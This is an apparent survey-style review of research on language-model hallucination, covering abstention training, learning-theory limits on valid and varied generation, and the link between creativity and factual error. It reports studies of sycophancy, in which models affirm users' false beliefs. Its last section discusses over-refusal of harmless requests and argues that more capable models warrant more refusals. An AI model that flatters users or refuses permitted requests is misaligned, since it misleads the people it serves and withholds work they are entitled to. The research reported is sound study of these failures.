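In three of the four models, the mixture brought abstention back to far above its original level. The smallest model's abstention rate barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Accuracy mostly fell by less than five points, though by up to ten on the AMC test, which has only 40 problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy further, and when they made up half the training problems, Llama's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

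Part of that loss could come from flawed data. When the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations by hand, about 13% were faulty. Any altered problem that still had an answer would have taught the model to abstain on a question it could solve.

Shi and colleagues interpret the high abstention on factual questions as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. Their tests can't quite establish this, because all the answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have done just as well on them.

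The reward also leaves an incentive to guess on problems that have answers, because abstaining on them earns the same as a mistake. The mixture teaches a model to recognize defective questions, but teaching it to abstain on sound questions that it can't solve requires a penalty for errors, like the one in *Honesty over Accuracy*.

### Approval and agreement

Training on human approval can reward falsehood in a similar way. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a mistaken belief. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, connect it to RLHF, which trains models on judgments from people who tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In the best-known early study, Sharma and colleagues found systematic sycophancy in five deployed assistants. They also found that people, and reward models trained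 on their judgments, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Preference training amplifies small majorities among raters, so it can turn a slight bias of this kind into a strong habit. If 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief, a model trained with β = 0.1 could agree with the user 88% of the time. But if the raters can check the claim and 80% of them prefer the correct answer, the optimal model gives it almost every time. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others, depending on what its raters know. Giving raters better information or time to check should reduce sycophancy.

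Sycophancy also makes it hard to interpret a model's apparent willingness to accept correction. Müller and colleagues point out that a model that changes its answer when a user objects may be accommodating the user, whether or not the objection is right. They also cite research showing that people rely too much on wrong answers that are confidently worded. If raters do the same, they will favor a confident guess over an honest "I don't know", much as accuracy scoring does.

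Training a model to be pleasant can have the same effect, even without raters. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, fine-tuned five models to give warmer answers. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks that included factual questions, medical advice and conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to affirm a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. Models fine-tuned to sound cold did not decline in the same way, so fine-tuning alone probably did not cause the decline.

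A warm answer can be correct, so training that also rewarded accuracy might avoid much of the loss in accuracy. But developers could miss this loss, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, which rarely include questions from users who are upset or already believe the wrong answer.

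## Whether reducing false statements reduces creativity

Penalizing false statements makes a model more cautious, which could make it less inventive. Fiction describes invented people and events, so a model that wrote only what it could support would write poor fiction. *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) suggests that hallucinations might even be a source of creativity.

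However, invention is not the same as error. A story about a dragon is not a hallucination, because nobody reads it as fact. Scientific ideas are harder to classify, because a new idea is often unverified rather than false. In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues point out that creative answers often go beyond established knowledge, so nobody can check them yet.

A model could therefore be both creative and truthful if it invented things only when the task called for it. Learning when to do so may be hard, because the training data mix fact and fiction. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) notes that the internet contains a vast amount of text about fictional universes.

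### How temperature affects variety and error

The simplest link between variety and error is temperature. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives each candidate i a score zᵢ. The temperature T controls how these scores become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp( zᵢ / T ) / Σ exp( zⱼ / T )

At a temperature of 1, the model samples tokens with the probabilities it learned in training. Lowering the temperature makes the likely tokens likelier, and raising it shifts probability toward the unlikely ones, but neither changes the tokens' ranking.

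Suppose a model is choosing among three words, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% at a temperature of 1. After "The capital of Australia is", the words are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, and after "The door opened and in came a", they are man, dog and ghost.

| Temperature | Canberra, or man | Sydney, or dog | Melbourne, or ghost | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 11% | 0.5% | 21% |
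| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 45% |
| 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% | 59% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes the ghost about 30 times as likely, but also raises the chance of naming the wrong capital from 12% to 46%. The formula uses only the scores, so it treats a question with one right answer the same way as an open-ended story. A user can still set a low temperature for facts and a high one for fiction. The conflict is harder to avoid when one answer needs both facts and fiction, as in a historical novel.

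Temperature affects real stories less than this example suggests. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people rated a sample of the stories on five-point scales. For each added unit of temperature, they rated the stories about 0.3 points more novel and about 0.24 points harder to follow.

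The researchers also compared the embeddings of 100 stories per temperature with the embedding of the model's default story, which it writes by always choosing the most likely token. Higher temperatures produced unusual stories sooner, but those stories were not much further from the default than those at lower temperatures. To keep the text readable, the researchers allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which may have limited the effect.

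Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* that temperature affected both invention and error in models' scientific ideas. They gave models 100 open-ended problems in fields from quantum physics to aerospace, and drew ten answers to each. Language models judged the answers, and people checked the classifications. An answer counted as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored well for originality and value and was reasonably feasible. These answers didn't have to contain anything false, so "inventive" describes them better. An answer counted as defective if it had factual errors, contradictions or serious violations of scientific principles.

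Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 made both inventive and defective answers less common in all five models tested. GPT-4o's inventive answers fell from 9.6% to 7.1%, and its defective answers fell from 1.3% to 0.6%.

Raising the temperature increases both invention and error, but changing the prompt can increase invention while reducing error. The standard prompt told models to stick to the facts, and a looser one encouraged innovative thinking. With the looser prompt, all six models tested gave inventive answers more often and defective ones less often, although the numbers of defective answers were small. GPT-4o's inventive answers rose from 9.6% to 18.6%, while its defective answers fell from 13 in 1,000 to five.

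### Three methods with different effects

If creativity and hallucination were inseparable, every method of reducing hallucination would make models less creative. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) tests three of these methods that developers can apply without retraining a model.

Chain of Verification (CoVe) is a self-checking method in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers those questions and revises the draft.

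Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) changes how a language model picks each token. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and DoLa reads a prediction from an early layer as well as from the last one. It subtracts the early layer's log-probabilities from the last layer's, which favors tokens whose probability rose between the two. Suppose an early layer gives Sydney 40% and Canberra 20%, and the last layer gives them 40% each. Canberra's probability has doubled while Sydney's has stayed the same, so with DoLa the model picks Canberra twice as often as Sydney.

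Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt.

Banerjee and colleagues measured two sides of creativity. Divergent creativity is the production of varied and unusual ideas, and convergent creativity is the ability to meet a task's requirements. One of their benchmarks, NeoCoder, has 199 programming problems with up to five constraints on the techniques a model may use. Its divergent score is the share of techniques in a program that appear in none of about 30 human solutions to the same problem. The other benchmark, CS4, asks for stories that satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. Its diversity score is

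diversity = (distinct pairs / all pairs) × (distinct triples / all triples) × (distinct quadruples / all quadruples)

where the pairs, triples and quadruples are sequences of neighboring words.

The table shows how each method changed divergent creativity, relative to the same model without it.

| Method | Stories | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking (CoVe) | +5% to +8% for two Llama models, about +2% for Mistral 7B | Up to +12.5% for the smallest Llama model, −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B |
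| Contrasting layers (DoLa) | Down about 8% for the smallest Llama model, 2% to 3% for the others | Mostly down, by up to 2.5% |
| Retrieval (RAG) | Not tested | −5% to +3% |

None of the methods changed convergent creativity much. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports the same for temperature.

The gains from self-checking on stories may be weak evidence of creativity, because the diversity score counts distinct word sequences, not ideas. A conventional plot in varied wording can score higher than a strange one in plain wording. The programming score comes closer to counting ideas, and gains on it were less consistent. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that asking questions leads the model to consider alternatives, but they did not test whether writing a second draft without the questions would work as well.

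To explain DoLa's losses, the researchers propose that early layers hold more exploratory ideas, which the subtraction removes. They trained simple classifiers on each layer's activity and found that early layers predicted divergent creativity best. When they amplified the five most predictive layers and suppressed the five least predictive, divergent creativity rose without a loss of convergent creativity. DoLa also discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, which would remove the ghost from the earlier example. This filter may explain some of the loss, but not the whole pattern, because the version that amplified and suppressed layers used the same filter and still raised divergent creativity.

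Retrieval may have had little effect because the retrieved passages were not much help. The programming problems were set in short narratives, while the document collection was mostly tutorials and technical documentation. Yang and colleagues built a collection specifically for their scientific problems, and retrieval then reduced the share of inventive answers in all six models, from 9.6% to 7.9% in GPT-4o. It also reduced defective answers in every model, so good retrieval may make answers less inventive in a way that the programming test did not detect.

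Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity but not how many false statements each method removed, so their results can't show how much creativity a model loses for a given gain in truthfulness. They do show that the effect on creativity depends on the method.

### Components shared by stories and wrong answers

In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between creativity and hallucination inside two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

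Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Glazer and colleagues treated each head as one component and split each feed-forward block into four. They switched off one component at a time, replacing its output with its average output so that it no longer responded to the particular text, and measured how much less creative the model's stories became.

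The researchers used two story-writing tests. One gives the model three words and asks for a story of at most five sentences that avoids the obvious plot. If the words are "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", the story must not be about filling up at a petrol station. The score, called surprise, measures how far the meaning shifts from each sentence to the next. The other test was CS4, with GPT-4 as the judge of creativity. They ranked each component by how much creativity fell without it, averaged the rankings from the two tests, and kept the top ten for each model.

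They then switched off each of these components while the models answered 2,000 factual questions from each of two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. As a control, they did the same with 200 components chosen at random. Switching off several of the creativity-linked components raised accuracy on both sets, by much more than switching off a random component usually did. With one of them off, Llama correctly placed the solar system's largest volcano on Mars instead of Venus. Qwen correctly named Germany instead of Italy as the host of the 2006 World Cup. The answers stayed about the same length, and the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, so switching off the components had not simply damaged the models.

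Some of the corrections only changed the format of an answer, because answers had to match the reference exactly. When asked for the decade in which the New Model Army was created, Qwen originally answered "1645", which was not false but did not match the reference. With a component switched off, it answered "1640s" and scored a point.

In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues steered the models' internal activity. For 50 sets of three words, they recorded this activity while a model wrote a creative story and again while it wrote a straightforward one. The average difference is a list of numbers, v, which they call the creativity direction. They added α·v to the model's activity at every token it generated, so a positive α pushes the model toward creative writing and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA and surprise in the stories.

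| α | Llama, accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1.5 | 50.2% | 0.036 | 48.0% | 0.062 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Surprise rose by more than 40% in both models from the lowest α to the highest, while accuracy fell by 10 points in Llama and 16 in Qwen. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because a direction computed only from stories changed the answers to trivia questions. But surprise and accuracy did not always change together. Qwen lost 7.5 points of accuracy at α = 1 without any gain in surprise, and Llama lost almost 30% of its surprise at α = −1.5 without any gain in accuracy.

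Steering toward the direction also affected scores on other creativity tests. It raised Llama's score for inventing unusual uses of common objects from 19.3 to 28.6. On a test of naming unrelated words, it improved Qwen's score but not Llama's.

Finally, the researchers computed a hallucination direction, the average difference in activity between wrong and right answers to 500 trivia questions. Its cosine similarity with the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, so the two directions overlap substantially.

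### Whether the trade-off is structural

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from how language models are built, not from prompting or sampling. Their experiments make a shared mechanism plausible in the two models they tested. Their claim about language models in general needs more support, because both models are small by current standards and the factual tests required only short answers.

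The overlap between components also seems partial. Of the ten components, the paper shows factual gains only for those that clearly beat the random controls. If the others support creative writing without harming factual accuracy, the two abilities are at least partly separable. The random controls are also a fairly easy comparison, because many components probably have little effect on anything. A harder test would compare the ten with components that matter just as much for an unrelated skill.

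As a control for the directions, Glazer and colleagues also computed one for positive versus negative sentiment in film reviews, which they expected to be unrelated to creativity. Its cosine similarity with the creativity direction was close to zero in Llama (−0.07) but −0.46 in Qwen. The minus sign matters little here, since defining the sentiment direction from positive to negative would make it +0.46. So directions for seemingly unrelated traits can overlap a good deal, which makes 0.74 less remarkable.

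Sentiment does not explain the link between creativity and hallucination, however. Its similarity to Qwen's hallucination direction was −0.39. If we remove the sentiment direction from both of the others, the similarity that remains is

( 0.74 − 0.46 × 0.39 ) / √( (1 − 0.46²) · (1 − 0.39²) ) ≈ 0.69

Unfamiliarity is a likelier confounder. Models tend to get questions wrong when the subject is obscure, and creative prompts also push them toward unusual content. Both directions could therefore partly represent unusual text, even if the model has no common mechanism for making things up. Researchers could test this by computing a direction from obscure and familiar questions that the model answers correctly, then comparing it with the creativity direction.

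Banerjee and colleagues found that self-checking raised their measures of divergent creativity in most models, which also counts against a single, fixed trade-off. The two studies can both be right because their methods differ. Switching off a component affects every token the model writes, so it weakens every skill that depends on that component, while self-checking leaves the components alone and corrects a finished draft. A model could use the same components to invent plots and wrong answers, and still remove the wrong answers afterwards. The findings conflict more directly on where creativity is located. Banerjee and colleagues found the strongest signals in early layers, while the components in the examples from Glazer and colleagues are in layers 10 to 17, around the middle of the models. This may be because one study trained its classifiers on programs and the other tested stories.

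Even a complete overlap in these two models would not show that training has to produce one. Researchers have reported shared components for other pairs of traits, such as truthfulness and refusal, and ordinary training does little to keep such traits apart. A single model trained to make fewer false statements without becoming less creative would be enough to show that the trade-off is avoidable.

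### Training for both aims

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come close to such a counterexample in *HARPO*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to write summaries without unsupported claims, to write well on creative prompts, or to do both.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Summaries with unsupported claims | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 17.0 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7% | 9.7 |
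| Writing reward only | 24.3% | 43.4 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.7% | 28.8 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 27.5 |

Training for only one aim worsened performance on the other, as the shared-mechanism account would predict. But the two combined methods each improved on the original model in both respects, so that model was well inside the Pareto frontier. HARPO gives the writing reward only when a judge model finds no unsupported claims in the answer, so good prose can't compensate for an invented fact. It also starts training with mostly creative prompts and gradually shifts to tasks that require faithfulness. HARPO improved both scores in four other models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

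The trained models still show a trade-off between creativity and factuality. Training only for writing gave a much higher creative score than HARPO did. Reversing the order of the training data raised the creative score to 34.3, but 9.6% of summaries then had unsupported claims.

The experiment has other limits. It measures faithfulness to a source rather than factuality, and its creative score measures writing quality rather than the variety of ideas. The same judge model supplied the reward and counted the unsupported claims in the final test, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

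The form of the reward also affects how much factuality training lowers general answer quality. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded Qwen3-8B only if retrieved documents contradicted nothing in its answer. Hallucinations in long answers fell by 39.3%, while the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell by only 1.4%. With a graded factuality score as the reward, the AlpacaEval score fell by 22.8%. None of the benchmarks specifically tested creative writing, so the study doesn't show whether the model's stories got worse.

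### Switching between fact and fiction

Glazer and colleagues suggest that future models could separate creative and factual modes more clearly, for example through prompt framing or different training objectives. If so, the trade-off is a property of current models, and developers might be able to remove it.

Current models already have some of what this would require. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports that models distinguish a flower's real color from its color in a portrait by tagging each color with its context. The same kind of tag distinguishes what is true from what a character believes.

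Fiction can also leave a model's representation of what is factual largely unchanged. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined how a model represented the truth of various statements after a conversation that included a story about a civilization inside the sun. The story changed these representations very little, and much less than conversations in which the model appeared to have played a role itself. Clearly labeled fiction may therefore pose less risk to later factual answers than role-play in which the pretense is only implied.

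## What mathematics says about output that is both valid and varied

Experiments on particular models can't show what is possible for every model. A branch of learning theory studies that question by simplifying language generation to a game about sets of strings. A generator that sees only valid examples usually can't learn to produce every valid string and no invalid ones. But it can eventually stop making errors and still cover a large share of the valid strings.

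### Generation as a game

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a language as any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. An adversary and a generator both know a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The list can be infinite but must be countable, meaning every candidate has a numbered place on it.

The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the true language, K, and lists its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each step, the generator outputs a string that the adversary hasn't listed yet and gets no feedback on whether the string was valid. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to K.

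In an older version of the game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner has to identify K instead of generating from it. Gold showed that this is impossible even for some simple families of languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when it is possible. Roughly, every candidate needs a finite set of telltale strings that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. Otherwise, a learner that guesses too broadly may never discover the mistake, because every string it sees fits its guess.

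A small example, with numbers in place of strings, shows the difficulty:

- L₁ contains every positive integer.
- For n ≥ 2, Lₙ contains the numbers from 1 to n and all multiples of 2ⁿ. L₃, for instance, is 1, 2, 3, 8, 16, 24 and so on.

The adversary starts by listing L₂. A successful learner must eventually guess L₂, since that could be the true language. Once it does, the adversary picks an n so large that Lₙ contains everything listed so far, and lists Lₙ until the learner guesses Lₙ. If the adversary repeats this forever, it lists every positive integer, so K is L₁, but the learner has guessed a wrong language infinitely often.

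Generation is much easier. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm wins their game for every countable list.

### Why the algorithm's output becomes narrow

An obvious strategy, generating from the first language on the list that fits the evidence, can fail. In the example, that language is always L₁. If K is L₅, a generator that outputs the smallest positive integer not yet listed will eventually keep outputting 6, which is not in K.

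Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by moving toward smaller languages. At step t, their basic method works as follows:

1. Take the first t languages on the list and discard any that lack a string the adversary has listed.
2. Keep a remaining language only if it lies inside every other remaining language that comes before it on the list.
3. Output the first unlisted string from the last language kept.

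The languages kept form a chain, each contained in the one before. The true language, K, eventually joins the chain permanently, because the adversary's strings rule out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of K. Every later language in the chain is then contained in K, so strings from the last language are valid even though the generator never identifies K.

The table shows what happens in the example if K is L₁ and the adversary lists the integers in order.

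| Step | Listed so far | Last language in the chain | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | L₁: all positive integers | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | L₂: 1, 2 and multiples of 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | L₃: 1 to 3 and multiples of 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | L₄: 1 to 4 and multiples of 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 to 10 | L₁₀: 1 to 10 and multiples of 1,024 | 1,024 |

Every output is valid, but the generator produces only powers of two, which make up 19 of the first million integers. The generator keeps narrowing its output because the evidence at step t fits both L₁ and Lₜ, and only strings from Lₜ are valid whether the true language is L₁ or Lₜ.

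Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the algorithm's early errors to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse. The algorithm narrows its output to avoid invalid strings in a language it doesn't know, whereas preference training can narrow a model's output even when the reward is accurate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every winning algorithm has to give up breadth, which is how much of the set of valid strings it can produce.

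### Full breadth would reveal the language

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answer this for a strict definition of breadth. They replace the adversary's list with n random examples from K, drawn from a distribution in which every string in K has some chance of appearing. Write S for the set of examples and supp(G) for all the strings that the trained generator G has any chance of producing. The two requirements are then

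consistency: P( supp(G) ⊆ K \ S ) → 1 as n grows

breadth: P( supp(G) ⊇ K \ S ) → 1 as n grows

where K \ S is the set of valid strings not among the examples. A consistent generator eventually can't produce anything invalid, and a generator with breadth eventually can produce every new valid string. If both hold, the generator's possible outputs are exactly the new valid strings.

They prove that this is impossible for any list of languages on which Gold's identification problem is unsolvable. The theorem applies to every generator for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. That includes any system that writes one token at a time, since a program can check in turn whether each token had a nonzero probability.

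The proof shows that a generator with both properties could be used to build a learner that identifies the language. After enough examples, the learner could go through all strings in order and check whether each was one of the examples or a possible output of the generator. This would correctly label every string as valid or invalid. In the example, the generator could produce 6 if K were L₁ but not if K were L₅, so the check would distinguish them. The learner could then guess the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong language before K conflicts with some label, so the guess would eventually settle on K. But no learner can do this for such a list, even from random examples, so the generator can't exist.

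Kalavasis and colleagues show that without the breadth requirement, the chance of an invalid output can fall exponentially with the number of examples for any countable list, so the extra difficulty comes from that requirement.

### Results for all generators

The theorem left open whether some more unusual kind of generator could avoid its limit. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) shows that there is a simple list on which every generator fails, even under a weaker requirement called exhaustive generation. Under this requirement, the examples stop at some point and the generator continues alone. It can still make finitely many errors, and its strings only have to cover K together with the examples and its earlier outputs.

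The list contains the set of all integers and, for every integer i, the set of integers from −i upwards. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's planned output includes only finitely many negative numbers. This must happen eventually, because the target set K could be the one that starts at 0. The adversary then adds −1 and continues until the planned output includes only finitely many numbers below −1. If it repeats this forever, it lists every integer, so K is the full set, but in every round the planned output has left out infinitely many integers.

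A second list shows that tolerating a single error can make an impossible task trivial. It contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all the others. Identification and exact breadth are both impossible here. But a generator can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, which covers everything with at most one mistake and so achieves exhaustive generation.

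Kalavasis and colleagues' original result covers every unidentifiable list but is limited to some generators, whereas Charikar and Pabbaraju's applies to any generator on particular lists. Both teams then extended the impossibility of exact breadth to every list that fails a version of Angluin's condition, with Kalavasis and colleagues doing so in a follow-up paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024).

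### Invalid examples restore both

The same reasoning also shows that a generator can identify K on any countable list, and then generate all of it, if it sees labelled examples of both valid and invalid strings. In the number example, it can start with L₁ and abandon it only when a label rules it out. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that post-training feedback, which can mark outputs as bad, may be crucial for reducing hallucination while limiting mode collapse.

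The theorem requires correct labels on examples that eventually include every invalid string, and real feedback falls well short of this. In preference data, the rejected answer may be valid. Programs that check mathematical answers come closer, but Song and colleagues found that models trained with such checks still lost diversity. The theorem shows that negative examples contain enough information for a generator to be both valid and broad, but not that current training methods use this information well.

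### Covering a positive share of the language

Full breadth is a severe requirement, because missing a single valid string counts as failure. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, instead ask what share of the language a generator covers. They put the strings of K in a fixed order and let O be the set of all valid strings that the generator ever outputs. Its lower density is

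lower density = lim inf |O ∩ {first N strings of K}| / N, as N → ∞

Lower density is the lowest share that the generator's coverage keeps returning to as N grows. Upper density, which uses lim sup instead, is the highest such share. Both are zero in the table above.

No generator can guarantee more than one half in this game, even if it knows K from the start, because the adversary can always list the first string that neither player has used, making it unavailable to the generator. For upper density, Kleinberg and Wei gave an algorithm that guarantees any share below one half on every countable list. For lower density, they proved a guarantee of at least 1/8 and noted that they had not tried to optimize it. Kleinberg and Wei later raised it to one half, as Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*.

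The number example shows how a generator can be broad and still eventually stop making errors. Suppose its cautious guess is the lowest-numbered language from L₂ onwards that fits the strings seen so far. Whenever a new string rules out that guess, the generator takes a risk on L₁ for one step and outputs the smallest unlisted integer. At all other steps it generates from the cautious guess.

If K is L₁ and the adversary lists the integers in order, every new number from the third step on rules out the guess, so the generator outputs 4, 5, 6, 7 and so on instead of powers of two. If K is L₅, the evidence can rule out L₂, L₃ and L₄ but never L₅, so the generator gambles at most three times and eventually stops making errors.

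The general algorithm also has to return to broader languages regularly while choosing one that is too broad only finitely many times. This is much harder on lists where sequences of narrow languages approach broader ones, which in turn approach still broader ones, to any depth.

These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems. A generator with a density of one half can still miss infinitely many strings. O also includes everything the generator outputs over an endless run, during which it keeps receiving new examples. A deployed language model is usually more like the generator at one point in that run, when its range of outputs can be narrow. Kleinberg and Wei also study algorithms that must name a language at each step and generate from it. On some lists, any such algorithm that eventually stays inside K must keep returning to languages whose density in K is arbitrarily close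 to zero. It can also name K itself infinitely often, but it can't determine when it has done so.

### Allowing errors to continue

Real models don't stop making errors after some finite time, so Panigrahi and colleagues let the generator make errors forever, as long as they make up at most a fraction β of its steps in the long run. For countable lists, this doesn't change what is possible, because a generator can already reach the best density with finitely many errors.

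The difference appears with uncountable collections, which are too large to put in a numbered list. For every β above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection on which a generator can achieve an error rate of β but no lower. On some collections, the adversary can prevent a given generator from ever producing a valid string.

For any error rate β above 0 and any breadth, measured as lower density, α from 0 to one half, there is a collection for which some generator achieves both figures at once and no generator can improve on either, even by giving up on the other. In these collections, a developer therefore has no trade-off to make between hallucination and breadth.

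This hierarchy has limited practical importance. There are only countably many computer programs, so all the languages that a program can recognize fit on one countable list. The guarantee of one half therefore applies to them, at least for an algorithm with unlimited computing power.

### Gaps that an average hides

Density measured along a single ordering can hide local failures. Suppose K is the positive integers and a generator produces all of them except, for every n, the n consecutive numbers starting at 10ⁿ. Its output has density 1 because the gaps take up a vanishing share of the integers, but the gaps get longer without limit. In a language model, a gap might be a topic or style that the model almost never produces.

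*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) therefore measures coverage within every large region, using lower Banach density. In one dimension, a region is a run of consecutive valid strings. The generator in the last example has a lower Banach density of zero because it skips arbitrarily long runs.

With this stricter measure, the best possible guarantee can be any value from zero to one half, depending on the list of candidates. Kleinberg and Wei give an exact formula for it. In one dimension, a single generator can achieve the best value for every possible K.

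In two or more dimensions, this is not always possible. Text embeddings, for instance, have many dimensions, and a region is a box in the embedding space. Kleinberg and Wei construct families of languages in which a generator that does as well as possible for one true language must do worse for another, so its designer has to decide which possible languages matter more. The trade-off is between kinds of coverage, since all the generators involved eventually stop making errors.

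Some of the difficulty comes from geometry. In more than one dimension, even a generator that is given K can have a lower Banach density of zero, because long, thin boxes may contain few valid strings relative to their size. Kleinberg and Wei exclude such boxes from their main results in higher dimensions.

### How far the results apply to real models

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that full breadth remains impossible even when the examples are random, rather than ordered by an adversary to mislead. The theorem is still a worst-case result, because it guarantees only that each generator will fail on some language on the list. The language a developer cares about may be an easier one.

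The ceiling of one half, by contrast, comes from the race between the players, in which the generator outputs one string for each example it receives. If it can output C strings per example, Kleinberg and Wei give the ceiling as C/(C+1), which is 91% for ten strings and 99% for 99. One half is therefore not an estimate of how much of a language a real model must miss.

Most of these guarantees also hold only eventually, and the generator has no way to determine when it has made its last error. Charikar and Pabbaraju improve on this with an algorithm that is reliable after a certain number of distinct examples, which depends on K and the list but not on the order of the examples. In the number example, five are enough if K is L₅. However, the generator isn't given K, so it still can't determine when it has enough examples. The algorithm also requires information about whether candidate languages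 have infinitely many strings in common, which membership checks alone can't always establish.

A model can escape the bound that Kalai and Vempala proved for calibrated models by abstaining, but the game doesn't allow abstention. Abstention would help with validity here but not with breadth. In the example where the adversary lists the integers in order, only the numbers already listed are certain to be valid, so a generator that answered only when certain would never produce anything new.

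Treating truth as membership in a set is another simplification, since statements can be partly right or become outdated. The setup also assumes that every training example is valid, whereas real training text contains falsehoods. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their positive result to prompts, which makes the setting more realistic, but each completed string is still either valid or invalid.

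The biggest gap between the theorem and practice is that its definitions of consistency and breadth do not depend on how likely each string is. A generator could follow Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm 99.9% of the time and otherwise output a random string, with every string having some chance of appearing. It would have full breadth and a long-run error rate of at most 0.1%. Many users would accept that error rate, though the generator is inconsistent under the theorem's definition. They would be less happy with its variety, because most valid strings would almost never appear.

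A standard language model is in the same position. It gives every token some probability, so unless its developers cut off unlikely tokens, it can in principle produce any string. By the theorem's definition it has full breadth, even if it gives nearly the same answer 50 times in a row. Kalavasis and colleagues list as an open problem the more practical question of how much of the true language's probability a generator must miss if it hallucinates at a given rate.

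## Safety training and the refusal of harmless requests

Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests that could lead to harm, but it often makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Some of this over-refusal comes from the training data or from treating refusal as all-or-nothing, and developers have found ways to reduce it. Some over-refusal would remain even if a model understood every request perfectly, because people with harmless aims and people with harmful ones can send the same request.

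### Two kinds of error

When a model decides whether to refuse a request, it acts as a classifier, and it can err by answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses every request above a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2. Both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. A better model separates the two averages by 4 instead of 2.

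| Distance between averages | Threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | 2% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Separating the requests better can reduce both.

Even a good classifier may refuse far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the better model with a threshold of 2 refuses about 23 harmless requests for every harmful one.

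The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better when

p > R / (R + M)

If answering one harmful request is as bad as refusing 99 harmless ones, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. A more capable model can do more damage when misused, which makes answering a harmful request worse relative to refusing a harmless one. This justifies more refusals unless the classifier that detects harmful requests also improves.

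### Harmless words that become cues for refusal

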